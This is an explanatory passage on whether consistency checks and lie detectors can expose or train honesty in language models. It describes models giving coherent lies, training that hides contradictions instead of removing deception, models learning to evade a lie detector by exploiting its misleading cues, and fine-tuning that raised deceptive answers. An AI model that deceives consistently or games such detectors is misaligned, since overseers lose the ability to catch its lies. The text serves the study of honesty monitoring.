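Qiu and colleagues prove that choosing coherent answers is equivalent to choosing those with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. They also prove that, among methods that favour short descriptions, the highest guaranteed accuracy comes from using the available model closest to the process that produced the right answers. This result applies to learning from some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Extending it to coherence alone, without any labels, depends on a conjecture. The theory also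 doesn't cover a model that has learned to mislead, whose most probable answers may be coherent lies.

### Training on the check

If consistent answers tend to be more accurate, developers could train models to be consistent. Honesty might be the easiest behaviour to learn under such training, because an honest model can answer every related question from one belief, while a lying model has to invent answers that fit together. Ten related answers form 45 pairs, any of which could contain a contradiction. Some of the questions may also concern facts the user can check, so a consistent lie would have to avoid those facts or become less false.

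The argument against penalizing disagreement is that the penalty doesn't specify which answer should change. Suppose a model asserts a claim with 90% confidence but gives it a 10% chance of being true when asked separately. If the penalty is the squared difference, it is 0.64, and training can reduce it to zero by lowering the assertion to 10% or by raising the separate report to 90%. If users also reward confident assertions, raising the report earns more reward. The model then misleads people as much as before, but without the contradiction that could have exposed it.

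Agreement can also rise while answers get worse, as when *RankAlign*'s training left models rejecting nearly every right answer to trivia questions. According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), training with a lie detector can make a model honest or lead it to evade the detector. The paper's detector responded mostly to whether an answer was true, but it also relied on misleading cues, and the researchers could write a response by hand that exploited them. Training that rewards a model for passing such a detector could teach it to exploit the same cues.

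One precaution is to keep some of the checks out of training. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 unethical answers that contained no confidence ratings. Under neutral instructions, its average commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, but its belief ratings hardly changed, so the low ratings that helped to identify deceptive answers remained. Other kinds of training might change the ratings too, because the same weights produce both the assertions and the ratings.

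Developers can also test a trained model on questions with known answers, using scenarios that give it a reason to mislead. If training has improved honesty, the model's assertions in these scenarios should move towards the answers it gave to neutral questions before training. If its neutral answers have moved towards the false assertions instead, the training has only hidden the contradiction.
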